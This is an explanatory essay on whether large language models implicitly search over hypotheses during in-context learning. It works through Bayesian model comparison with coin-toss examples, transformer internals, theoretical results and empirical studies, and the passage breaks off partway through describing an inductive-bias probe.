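# Do large language models search over hypotheses implicitly?

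## What does it mean to search over hypotheses without listing them?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. One side effect of training it on enormous amounts of writing is that it can pick up rules from examples in a prompt. Given the lines "−1 → 3", "3 → 7" and "7 → 11", followed by "11 →", a capable model will continue with 15, which fits the obvious rule "add 4". Neither addition nor a list of possible rules appears in the prompt, and "add 4" isn't the only rule that fits. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, used the same numbers to make this point. The function −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11 also fits the three examples, but it turns 11 into about −19.9.

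So something in the network steers it toward 15 and away from −19.9. One explanation is that the network's internal numbers and wiring encode a large space of possible rules, and that running the network on a prompt amounts to selecting among them. We can call this implicit hypothesis search, because the network would arrive at a fitting rule without listing candidates anywhere. The idea has no single author and combines research on how models learn from prompts, Bayesian prediction, the internals of neural networks, and programs that write programs.

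### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in a form that suits our question. Software splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). That vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token position that every later layer reads from and adds to. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

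The layers alternate between two kinds. Attention layers move information between positions using "heads", each of which reads from the residual stream at one token and writes to it at another. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run of this process, from prompt to probabilities.

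The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply by, the biases are constants that they add, and the architecture specifies which layers exist and how they connect. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. After training they normally stay fixed, so in-context learning, i.e. adapting to a task from examples in the prompt, happens without changing them. A prompt about adding 4 and a prompt about adding 9 use the same weights but produce different activations, which are the numbers that flow through the network during the forward pass. Anything the network has inferred about the rule must therefore be in the activations.

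A simplified transformer described by Elhage and colleagues shows why attention matters for this. It has no layers, only the step that turns a token into a vector and the step that turns a vector into a prediction. It can't move information between positions, so the best it can do is predict each token from the one just before it ("Obama" after "Barack"). After "11 →" it would predict whatever tends to follow an arrow, and the three examples would have no effect.

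### Hypotheses, classes and explicit selection

A hypothesis is a specific rule or process that could have produced the data, such as "add 4" or "a coin that lands heads 70% of the time". A hypothesis class is a set of hypotheses of the same kind, such as all rules of the form "add c". The model space is the full set of hypotheses or classes that a learner can consider.

Statisticians often call a class of hypotheses a "model", which is confusing when the topic is language models. MacKay (1991) adds to the confusion by applying Bayesian model comparison to neural networks, treating a whole network architecture as one candidate. In implicit hypothesis search, the candidates are inside a single network.

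Explicit model selection is a procedure with four steps:

1. State the candidates.
2. Score each one against the data.
3. Compare the scores.
4. Choose the best candidate, or average the candidates' forecasts with more weight on those that scored well.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated agent that searches over an explicit list of hypotheses. In a game with three coloured balls, the agent has to discover the rule that determines the correct colour. The true rule is to copy the colour of the left ball if the centre ball is red, the centre ball if it is green, and the right ball if it is blue. The designers gave the agent 81 possible rules, and it updates a probability for each as evidence comes in, so anyone can print the list to see what it was considering. Once the odds for the leading rule against all the others pass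 16 nats, or roughly nine million to one, the agent drops the rest and commits. In one game this happened on trial 18. In a batch of 64 games the agent committed to the wrong rule once, after only six trials, so even a strict threshold doesn't guarantee the right answer.

People wrote the list, as they typically do. Bayes' theorem tells us how to score and compare the candidates, but MacKay points out that it doesn't help us invent them. In the last step, he also prefers averaging over the candidates to choosing one. An ideal Bayesian forecast sums the predictions of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

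### A coin, worked through

Suppose a coin is either a "fair coin", which is a single hypothesis, or a "coin of unknown bias", which is a class containing every chance of heads p from 0 to 1, all equally likely before the first toss. Someone tosses the coin ten times, writes down the exact sequence, and counts 8 heads.

Under the fair coin, any particular sequence of ten tosses has probability (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024. Under the unknown bias, the probability depends on p. If p is 0.8, the sequence has probability 0.8⁸ × 0.2², about 1/149. If p is 0.1, it is close to zero. The average over all values of p is the integral of p⁸(1 − p)² from 0 to 1, which is 8! × 2!/11! = 1/495. This average is called the marginal likelihood of the class, or its evidence. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor, here 1024/495, so the data favour unknown bias by about 2.07 to 1. That is weak support,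 probably weaker than most people would guess from 8 heads in 10.

The same calculation for other counts gives:

| Heads in 10 | Fair coin | Unknown bias | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 2.07 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias |
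| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for unknown bias |

In the row for 5 heads, the unknown-bias class comes out behind the fair coin, even though it includes p = 0.5 and so at its best fits the data equally well. The class also includes all the other values of p, which fit worse and lower its average. Before any toss, the class gives every count of heads from 0 to 10 the same probability, 1/11 or about 9%, while the fair coin gives 25% to 5 heads and only 4% to 8. A class that allows for every outcome can't put much probability on any one of them. Large classes are therefore penalized automatically, without an added preference for simplicity, and this effect is called Bayesian Occam's razor. MacKay splits the marginal likelihood into the best fit times an "Occam factor". With 8 heads, the best fit is 1/149 and the Occam factor is about 0.30.

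The penalty can change the conclusion. A worked exercise in Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics 331-Week 2* considers a result of 9 heads. A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.02 and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. The Bayesian calculation, starting from even odds, gives a 90% probability that the coin is biased, which leaves a 10% probability that it is fair.

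These numbers depend on the assumption that all biases are equally likely, and someone who expected only slight biases would get different numbers. MacKay compared the class of all "add n" rules with a class of cubic rules on the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11, which fits "add 4", and the data favoured "add n" by about forty million to one. He grants that the exact figure also depends on an assumption, the range of values he allowed each rule. The cubic class is penalised whatever the range, because it has more free parameters and can produce many more sequences.

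The last step is to forecast the next toss, either by choosing the more probable hypothesis or by averaging over both. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, with even odds at the start, the unknown-bias hypothesis has a posterior probability of 67%. Under that hypothesis, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for a fair coin. Choosing the more probable hypothesis therefore gives a forecast of 0.75. Averaging the two forecasts, weighted by the hypotheses' posterior probabilities, gives about 0.67 (the match with the 67% is a coincidence). This average is called the posterior predictive.

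A next-token predictor outputs this kind of probability, but the probability doesn't show how it was computed. A lookup table with eleven entries, one for each possible count of heads in the first ten tosses, would give the same forecast for the eleventh toss without representing a fair coin, a class of hypotheses or a marginal likelihood.

MacKay also shows that the marginal likelihood of a class is the product of its one-step forecasts. For a sequence of eight heads and then two tails, the unknown-bias class assigns probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9 to the heads, then 1/10 and 2/11 to the tails. The product of all ten is again 1/495. So multiplying good forecasts of each next item gives the score that explicit selection would compute, even if the system making the forecasts never computes an integral.

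### Where the searching could happen

"Search" has at least three meanings in this area, and it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

Training is a search over possible settings of the network's weights. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the network predicts text better. The search produces one network and finishes before anyone types "−1 → 3".

Whether that finished network selects among hypotheses while it reads a prompt is a separate question. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, are careful about the difference. They trained small transformers on puzzles where the correct Bayesian answer is known, and they claim that the networks' outputs match the posterior predictive over hidden features of the task, such as which of many possible pairings produced the examples in the prompt. They expressly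 do not claim a Bayesian posterior over the weights. (The same paper includes a proof that, under ideal conditions, training on prediction favours exactly this kind of forecast.)

They also do not claim general model selection, because narrowing down hypotheses within a known class is easier than identifying the class. A network could be good at the first task and bad at the second. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, set up a case that separates the two. The numbers 0 to 15 are arranged in a circle, and a hidden function either shifts every number by the same amount or pairs inputs with outputs arbitrarily, one to one. The first example determines the size of the shift, if there is one, but gives no evidence about whether there is one, so the Bayes factor is exactly 1. A second example that agrees with the shift raises it to 15 to 1 in favor of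 a shift, and a third raises it to 210 to 1.

Models can also search by writing candidates out as text. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), a language model writes possible rules in English, turns some of them into code and runs the code on the examples. In *ALBI* (2026), the model proposes logical rules and a separate logic program checks them. This is much closer to explicit selection, since anyone can read the candidates, but where they come from remains hidden. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) treats a request for hypotheses as drawing samples from an implicit distribution inside the model, so the written list shows only a few samples from that distribution.

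A model's written reasoning and next-token probabilities can disagree. Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, examples from a function that undoes itself (if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3). Judged by its raw next-token probabilities, the model got 21.4% of the answers right, and where the evidence was strong it put 98.7% probability on the correct answer. When asked to think step by step, it got 9.0% right, close to the 6.25% expected from random guessing. Its written reasoning correctly ruled out repeated outputs but missed the pattern and ended in a guess. The test used one prompt template, a small sample and a model that is now old, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. But the result suggests caution about treating a model's written reasoning as a record of what happened in the forward pass.

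### What hangs on the answer

The main question is about a trained network whose weights are fixed. When it infers a rule from examples in its prompt, does anything inside it count as selecting among hypotheses, and how closely does that process match the four steps of the explicit procedure?

A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model searched over hypotheses. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, discusses a test in which the model is told that Lily is a white swan and Greg is a swan, then asked for Greg's colour. The model may answer "white" because it formed the hypothesis that swans are white, because it memorised the answer, or by luck.

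If the network does hold something like a set of weighted candidate rules, researchers trying to interpret it could look for those candidates and their weights. They could find the runner-up as well as the leading rule, predict what the model will do if another example rules out the leader, and maybe change its behaviour by strengthening one candidate. They could also tell apart two rules that agree on every example so far, before seeing a case where the rules give different answers.

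If instead the outputs match Bayesian selection but nothing inside the model corresponds to the candidate hypotheses, as with the lookup table for the coin, Bayes' rule still predicts the model's behaviour well on the kinds of prompt that researchers have tested. But looking for the hypotheses inside the model would be a waste of effort, and the match could fail without warning on prompts unlike anything in the training data.

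The explanation might also be more thoroughly wrong, and the model might get 15 from a mix of memorised sums and shortcuts. In that case it would be misleading to talk about the model's "hypotheses", and anyone interpreting the model would have to check the explanation task by task. The same network could well handle different kinds of rule differently, so what is true for "add 4" may not be true for a rule about swans.

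## Why would next-token training put a hypothesis space in the weights?

The web text used for training comes from novelists, programmers, lawyers and people arguing about football, usually with no label identifying the kind of source. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*. After "Mr.", a Harry Potter book will probably continue with "Dursley", and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory* with "Wonka". A network that ignores the earlier text can only split its probability between the two names, while one that uses an earlier "Mr. Wonka" can put nearly all of it on "Wonka". They trained small transformers on an artificial version of this mixture, and the networks' predictions were uncertain at the first name and confident afterwards.

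The argument has three premises: training text comes from many hidden sources, a predictor has to infer the source to predict well, and the predictor with the lowest expected error is the posterior predictive, with the sources as the hypotheses. It follows that a well-trained network will behave as if it held a prior over sources and updated it as it processed text. Weights and biases are all that training leaves behind, so they would have to encode the prior and the sources in some form.

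### The proof

Agarwal and colleagues give a short proof of the third premise, which was already well known. Adapted to plain text, it needs six symbols:

- θ is a source, and π(θ) is the share of training sequences that come from it.
- c is the context (the text so far), and y is the next token.
- p(y | c, θ) is the probability that source θ continues c with y.
- q(y | c) is the probability that the network gives to y.

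For each token, training charges the network a penalty of −log q(y | c). This is zero if the network gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The expected penalty, known as the cross-entropy loss, is

L(q) = E[−log q(y | c)],

where E means the average over everything the sources might write: pick a source with probability π(θ), let it write a context, then let it write the next token.

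Now take a single context c and ignore which source wrote it. Let p(y | c) be the fraction of the time that y comes next. The average penalty on this context splits into two parts:

−Σ p(y | c) log q(y | c) = −Σ p(y | c) log p(y | c) + Σ p(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)],

with each sum running over all possible next tokens. The first part doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far q is from p, which is never negative and is zero only when the two match. So the best the network can do is to output q(y | c) = p(y | c), in this context and every other one that occurs.

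The last step brings the sources back. By the ordinary rules of probability,

p(y | c) = ∫ p(y | c, θ) p(θ | c) dθ, where p(θ | c) is proportional to π(θ) p(c | θ).

The second formula is Bayes' theorem, with π(θ) as the prior and p(θ | c) as the posterior. The first is the posterior predictive.

Training only rewards the network for matching p(y | c), the frequency with which each token y follows each context c. Hypotheses enter only when we rewrite that frequency using a posterior over sources, and the network need not compute the frequency that way.

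### The coin again

Suppose that half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from coins with an unknown bias, drawn at random for each sequence. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, the best forecast of heads is then the weighted average from the earlier example, 0.326 × 0.5 + 0.674 × 0.75 = 0.669. If a network considered only the more likely class and output 0.75, its loss would be only about 0.024 bits higher per prompt on average, so training favours the exact answer, but only weakly.

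Like the earlier lookup table, a network can output 0.669 without representing either model. For 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 heads in 10 tosses, the best forecasts are about 0.50, 0.53, 0.57, 0.67, 0.80 and 0.91. These values lie on a smooth curve, which a small network could fit as a function of the number of heads. For the unknown-bias class alone, the forecast has a simple formula, the number of heads plus 1 divided by the number of tosses plus 2. For 8 heads in 10 tosses this gives 9/12, or 0.75, exactly the same as integrating over every possible bias.

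The network does have to keep track of more than its current forecast. The right forecast for heads is 0.5 both before any toss and after 5 heads in 10. If the next toss is heads, the forecast should rise to 0.58 in the first case but only to 0.51 in the second. Riechers and colleagues point out that, in general, two contexts can have the same next-token probabilities and still require different forecasts later. But for the coin, it is enough to track the number of tosses and the number of heads, and neither count is a hypothesis or the probability of one.

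This gap between matching the answer and doing the inference is the central difficulty with the argument.

### The founding papers

The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the Bayesian reading of in-context learning to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021). In their example, the prompt contains the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", then "Marie Curie was", and the language model GPT-3 continues with "Polish". On their account, the network has learned from its training text that short biographies go from name to nationality to occupation. The prompt looks like pieces of such biographies, so the network infers that kind of source and continues with Curie's nationality.

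The proof assumes that each document is generated by a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each one. A "concept", which plays the role of a hypothesis, sets the probabilities of the moves. The proof also assumes that the network has matched its training distribution perfectly.

The hard part is that prompts don't look like documents, because no biography jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". Their theorem gives a condition under which the evidence inside the examples outweighs the confusion from these jumps:

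KL₁(θ*‖θ) + … + KLₖ(θ*‖θ) > ε_start + ε_delim.

Here θ* is the concept behind the prompt, θ is any other concept, and k is the number of tokens in each example. Each KL term measures how differently the two concepts predict one of those tokens. The two ε terms bound the error from starting each example abruptly and from the separator between examples. If the condition holds for every other concept, each one's likelihood relative to θ* shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, until only θ* counts in the average. The averaging therefore selects θ* without a separate selection step.

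The theorem also requires that the right concept was among those in the training data, and that the separator isn't much more likely under one concept than another. It covers only the network's top answer as the number of examples goes to infinity, so we can't use it to predict whether a network will output 0.669 or 0.75 after ten tosses.

Xie and colleagues then trained small networks on artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and with their length, as the theory predicted. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, which supports the premise about many sources. It also failed when the prompts came from concepts absent from training, so whatever hypothesis space these networks had acquired didn't extend far beyond the training concepts. A 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy and an LSTM (an older type of network)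 reached 96%, although the LSTM's loss on held-out text was slightly higher. Low loss is therefore only a rough indication of how well a network infers the source from a prompt, which weakens an argument based on loss.

A month later, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, turned the same mathematics into a recipe. They train a "prior-data fitted network" on purpose to imitate Bayesian inference:

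1. Write a program that generates random tasks. This is the prior.
2. Draw a task and generate a small dataset from it.
3. Hide some of the answers, have the network predict them from the rest, and adjust its weights.
4. Repeat with a new task each time.

After that the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a real dataset, and the network outputs forecasts in one forward pass.

This is a case of amortised inference, which means training a network to output the result of an inference directly instead of carrying out the inference afresh for each dataset. Most of the computation happens during training. The usual alternative, Markov chain Monte Carlo, moves through the space of hypotheses collecting samples, and has to start again for every new dataset. Müller and colleagues compared the two on Gaussian processes (a flexible family of curves) with unknown settings. Their network came closer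 to the correct forecasts than a leading Monte Carlo method and was 1,000 to 8,000 times faster.

They point out that the network produces these forecasts "without ever instantiating the posterior". So training a network only to give Bayesian answers doesn't require it to form a list of weighted hypotheses. Designers can, however, train for the posterior directly. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to output samples from the posterior, and the samples were about as good as those from Monte Carlo.

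Prior-data fitted networks are probably the best evidence that a forward pass can approximate Bayesian inference, but they are a weaker guide to language models. Müller and colleagues specified the prior themselves and removed all information about the order of the examples, so that order couldn't affect the predictions. Nobody specified a language model's prior, and the model processes its examples in sequence.

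### How far real networks are from the ideal

The theorem describes a network with unlimited data and capacity, which is far from any real model. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Dalal and Misra (2024) describe the perfect language model as a table with a row for every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and prompts of 8,000 tokens, the table would have 50,000⁸⁰⁰⁰ rows. They call this ideal "impossible to achieve in practice", and any real model is a compressed approximation of it.

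In small, controlled settings, the approximation can be very good. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a trained transformer with the exact Bayesian answer for 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions and finds the two very close. But in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), transformers matched the Bayesian forecast less well as the number of data dimensions and mixture components increased.

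Networks sometimes depart from the optimal strategy in a useful way. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) examines networks trained on data from a limited set of tasks, where the optimal strategy is to memorise the set. When the set contained enough different tasks, the networks instead made predictions as if any task of that kind were possible. They had effectively acquired a broader prior than the one in their training data, which the theorem doesn't predict.

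For full-sized language models, the evidence is mixed. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed seven models up to 100 coin flips, one per turn of a conversation, and measured the probability each model gave to heads. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0% or 100%. A different prior could explain some of this early on, but it is a poor explanation after 100 flips, when most reasonable priors give nearly the same forecast. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, which are now old. They had also been trained further to follow instructions, and the proof doesn't cover that extra training.

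Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, used a test that doesn't assume a particular prior. They asked a model for the probability of heads on the next toss, let it invent some tosses, asked again, and averaged the second answer over many runs. For a Bayesian who thinks the order of tosses is irrelevant, that average must equal the first answer, because invented tosses carry no new information. After 50 real tosses, most models roughly passed when they invented 25 more, though GPT-4 did not. Failures were more common when they invented 100. The researchers concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian, but they acknowledge that small errors add up over long runs, which makes the shorter tests fairer.

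In reply, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models aren't exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples often changes their output. They argue that what matters is the cost. Two Qwen 2.5 models, shown 256 random binary symbols, lost only 0.020 and 0.011 bits on the next symbol compared with the Bayesian forecast. (This is after mixing in a small uniform probability as a safeguard.)

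That is a good answer to the objection that the deviations are large, but it is weaker evidence of inference, because reporting the observed frequency would also score well after 256 symbols. Chlon and colleagues found that the models were closer to the Bayesian forecast than to the raw frequency, mostly when there were few examples. But the raw frequency is easy to beat because it gives zero probability to anything that hasn't happened yet. The add-one rule from the coin example, which is both a smoothed frequency and a Bayesian forecast, avoids this problem.

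### Does the text have hidden sources?

The argument also assumes that the data come from hidden sources. De Finetti's theorem supports this assumption for coin tosses: if the order of an endless series of observations doesn't affect its probability, the series is equivalent to one from a hidden source picked at random. The theorem doesn't cover text, because the order of words matters. Riechers and colleagues give a more general argument that doesn't need the assumption. For any random process, they group together all contexts that give the same probabilities for what follows. A good predictor has to tell these groups apart, whether or not a hidden author, topic or rule produced the data.

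This preserves the claim that prediction requires inference from context, but the groups needn't correspond to anything we would call a hypothesis. Even with the coin, the hypotheses are partly our choice. We could describe two classes of coins, or a single class in which half have a bias of exactly 0.5 and the rest have biases spread evenly from 0 to 1. The two descriptions assign the same probability to any given sequence, so we couldn't tell from a network's forecasts, however accurate, whether it was comparing two classes or estimating one number.

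### Behaving like Bayes and computing it

A single forecast shows very little about what a network has inferred. A forecast of 0.669 could come from averaging over our two models or from being certain that the coin lands heads 66.9% of the time. Longer forecasts can distinguish these cases, since the average gives two heads in a row a 47.0% chance, while certainty gives 44.7%. With enough such forecasts, researchers can try to recover a network's implicit prior, but even a perfectly recovered prior would describe the network's behaviour without showing how it computes its answers.

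A task can be too large to memorize and still leave room for a shortcut. In the pairing puzzles that Agarwal and colleagues used, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to pair 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network saw 100,000 of them, so memorized pairings can't explain why its forecasts matched the Bayesian answer. But for an input it hasn't seen, the correct forecast is to spread the probability evenly over the outputs that haven't appeared yet. A network can do that by keeping track of which of the 20 outputs have appeared, without considering any complete pairing.

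In their test with hidden Markov models, each sequence came from a new process, and the right forecast depended on updating the probabilities of five hidden states at every step. The transformer's forecasts were again very close to the right ones. This task has no obvious shortcut like counting heads, so something like the Bayesian update seems to be the simplest explanation, though the outputs alone can't confirm it.

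The other reply is to look inside trained networks. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) compares the internal states of recurrent networks with those of ideal Bayesian agents and finds that the ideal agents' computations can approximately simulate the networks'. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) goes further and describes the mechanism in its networks as "genuine Bayesian inference for the task", but cautions that the results don't transfer directly to large models. If that reading is right, training can produce the inference itself, at least in small networks, and not just the answers, which are all the proof alone establishes.

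## Is training itself the search?

Training rewards Bayesian forecasts, but that doesn't explain how training finds a network that can produce them. One answer is that training is itself a search through hypotheses. The architecture fixes which functions a network can express, and each setting of the weights and biases picks out one of them. A hypothesis in this sense is a complete function from prompts to forecasts, which is much bigger than a rule like "add 4".

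The search is gradient descent. At each step, it calculates for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of training text, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In continuous time this is dw/dt = −τ dL/dw, where w is the weights, L is the loss and τ is the learning rate. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a single candidate, whereas explicit model selection compares several.

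### The analogy with Solomonoff induction

The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program of ℓ bits gets a prior weight of about 2^(−ℓ). A program that is 20 bits shorter than another is therefore favored by about a million to one before any data is considered. "Add 4" would get a higher prior weight than the cubic rule that also fits −1, 3, 7, 11, because a program for the cubic has to contain more numbers.

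The forecast is the posterior predictive over all these programs, and it comes with a guarantee. Let M(x) be the probability that the whole mixture gives to some data x, and p(x) the probability that one particular program gives to it. That program is one term in the sum, so M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ) p(x). Taking logarithms,

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ p(x) + ℓ.

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any program of length ℓ by at most ℓ bits, however long the data. Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish, and even cut-down versions take exponentially long.

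Some researchers argue that in deep learning, gradient descent finds simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the training data. The idea has circulated for years at the leading AI companies and among researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. Its proponents present it as a hypothesis that they have yet to state precisely.

The best evidence for the view that training is itself the search comes from networks whose algorithms researchers have reverse-engineered. Nanda and colleagues (2023) analysed a small transformer that had learned to add numbers modulo 113, so that totals wrap round to 0 after 112. Its training data contained sums and answers but no trigonometry. The network first memorised its examples, then came to represent each number as an angle on a circle. To add 100 and 20, it combines 100/113 of a full turn with 20/113 of a turn, which makes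 one full turn plus 7/113, so the answer is 7. The score for each possible answer c depends on cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) for a few values of k, and these cosines all reach their maximum when c is right.

Olah and colleagues (2020) found a similar construction in InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs. A neuron that responds to cars gets strong inputs from neurons that respond to wheels, windows and car bodies, and those neurons get input from detectors for simpler shapes.

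Indirect evidence also comes from Zhang and colleagues (2017), who trained the same image network twice, once with correct labels and once with random ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but only the version trained on correct labels could label new photographs. A preference for simple programs can explain the difference, because a fairly simple program links real photographs to real labels, while for random labels no program is simpler than a lookup table. The size of the space of functions can't explain it, because it was the same both times.

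Proponents admit that clean cases like modular addition are rare. They suggest that the tools are inadequate, since standard neuroscience methods would also fail to find the program in a chip running Atari games. This is a fair reply to the claim that no program exists, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### What counts as searching for a program?

A critic trained in program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs, objected that the claim had little content. Programs can be seen as elaborate curves, so any curve-fitting method could be described as searching for programs. The critic also objected to the name, because "program synthesis" has had a specific meaning for decades. It usually refers to searching a restricted set of programs, and one standard technique is to try every program in turn.

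The reply was that the interesting claim is that fitting a function by gradient descent tends to end in a simple algorithm made of parts. That would be surprising, since fitting a polynomial doesn't do that in any interesting sense. The converse, that searching for programs is a kind of function fitting, is trivial. The critic accepted much of this and wondered who would doubt it, but expected networks to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest, with many fragile connections between the parts, as in biology.

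By the end of the exchange, the two sides disagreed more about words than about networks. The proponent thinks that gradient descent builds a program piece by piece rather than enumerating candidates. If so, training resembles Solomonoff induction in its result but not its method, and it is a search only in the loose sense that it follows the slope of the loss downhill.

The proponents also name two problems they haven't solved. One is how to tell programs apart. A lookup table and the circle method can give identical answers to every sum, so a program has to be more than the function it computes. But weights vary continuously, and a smooth path from one method to the other has no obvious point where the first program stops and the second begins. The other problem is that no one knows why small local steps should lead to simple programs, and some very short programs are hard for gradient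 descent to learn.

### The architecture as a prior

A more precise account replaces the notion of a program with a measure of how much of the space of weights each function takes up. *Parsimonious Inference* (2021) connects this idea to Solomonoff's, treating any choice of architecture and prior over its weights as a restriction of prior belief. *The Universality Lens* (Feder, Urbanke and Fogel, 2025) develops the idea into a bound on learning.

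Suppose we set a network's weights at random. It will then compute some function, and if we repeat this many times we get a distribution over functions. This is the architecture's prior. Now take a target, the process that really generated the data, and let W be the share of random settings whose forecasts are within ε bits per symbol of the target's (measured by KL divergence). An ideal learner forecasts with the posterior predictive, here an average over all settings of the weights. The bound follows in three steps:

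1. Ignore every setting that isn't close to the target. The average then gives the data at least W times the probability that the close settings give it by themselves.
2. Ignoring the others therefore costs at most log₂(1/W) bits, once, over the whole dataset.
3. The close settings cost at most ε extra bits per symbol.

For n symbols, the expected extra loss per symbol is at most ε + (1/n) log₂(1/W), where W is the share of random settings that are close enough to the target. If that share is about one in a million, log₂(1/W) is 20 bits, so the second term is 0.02 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols. If the share is one in 2^1,000,000, the second term takes 50 million symbols to fall to the same level. Feder and colleagues call the first kind of target simple and the second complex. The bound depends on the share of settings near the target and doesn't include the total number of functions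 the network can express.

This would help explain why huge networks don't simply memorise their training data. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. Functions that need only a few working parts leave the other weights free to take almost any value, so these functions fill a large part of the space of possible weights. A linear model has much less of this duplication, so all its functions are about equally complex.

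The bound has limits as an account of real training. It applies to an average over all settings of the weights, whereas gradient descent ends with one. Feder and colleagues point out that a noisy version of gradient descent samples from the right posterior, so averaging several trained networks would approximate the ideal learner, but companies don't normally train language models this way. The bound also assumes that the network can express the target function.

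### What biases, depth and attention contribute

A network with a single neuron shows the effect of a bias. Let its output be a × max(0, bx + c), where x is an input between 0 and 1, a and b are weights, and c is the bias. Without c, the output could only be a straight line through the origin, but the bias also allows an offset or a bend. If we pick b and c at random between −1 and 1, there is a 3/8 chance that bx + c is never positive, which makes the output zero everywhere. So this architecture has a strong prior for one very simple function, even though nobody designed it to.

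Depth lets later layers use the results of earlier ones. Some families of functions take exponentially more weights to express in a shallow network than in a deep one. Depth can also change the prior over functions without changing which functions are possible. Feder, Fogel and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Layered Simplex Architecture for Large Alphabets*, using a model simple enough to solve exactly. Each layer is a random probability distribution over an alphabet of symbols. The model multiplies the layers together, symbol by symbol, and rescales the result to add up to 1. For example, the layers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) combine to give about (0.81, 0.08, 0.11), which is more lopsided than either layer.

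With one layer, every distribution is equally likely and the best forecast is the add-one rule from the coin example. With more layers, the prior shifts towards distributions in which a few symbols dominate. When the alphabet has a million symbols and a few are very common, one layer loses 11.36 bits per symbol over 1,000 symbols compared with knowing the source, while the best depth loses 0.23. Averaging over all depths from 0 to 138 loses at most 7.1 bits more in total than the best depth. This model has no attention and no gradient descent, so it only illustrates how depth could shape a real network's prior.

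Attention lets a network gather evidence from different places in the prompt. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) suggest that attention and the MLP layers can divide the work of prediction. For a source in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, attention can find earlier occurrences of the current symbol and count what came next. The MLP layers can then turn the counts into a forecast, for instance by the add-one rule.

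Predicting some sources requires evidence from the whole sequence. In one test, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of values, and this assignment changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had a loss about 0.14 bits per symbol higher than a predictor that knew the source. The gap was about 0.04 bits for eight-layer transformers and 0.038 for the ideal Bayesian forecaster. The larger networks also had more training, so we can't credit the whole improvement to depth.

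### Did a network trained on orbits find Newton's law?

If training searches for simple programs that explain the data, we might expect a network trained on planetary orbits to find the law of gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

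Kepler could also predict orbits very well, using ellipses, before Newton explained them with forces. To tell the two apart, the researchers designed an "inductive-bias probe", which examines how a network generalises from a little new data:

1. Choose a candidate for what the network has learned, and work out which "state" it assigns to each input. For Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
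2. Generate many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset. (Fine-tuning is further training, so it changes the weights.)
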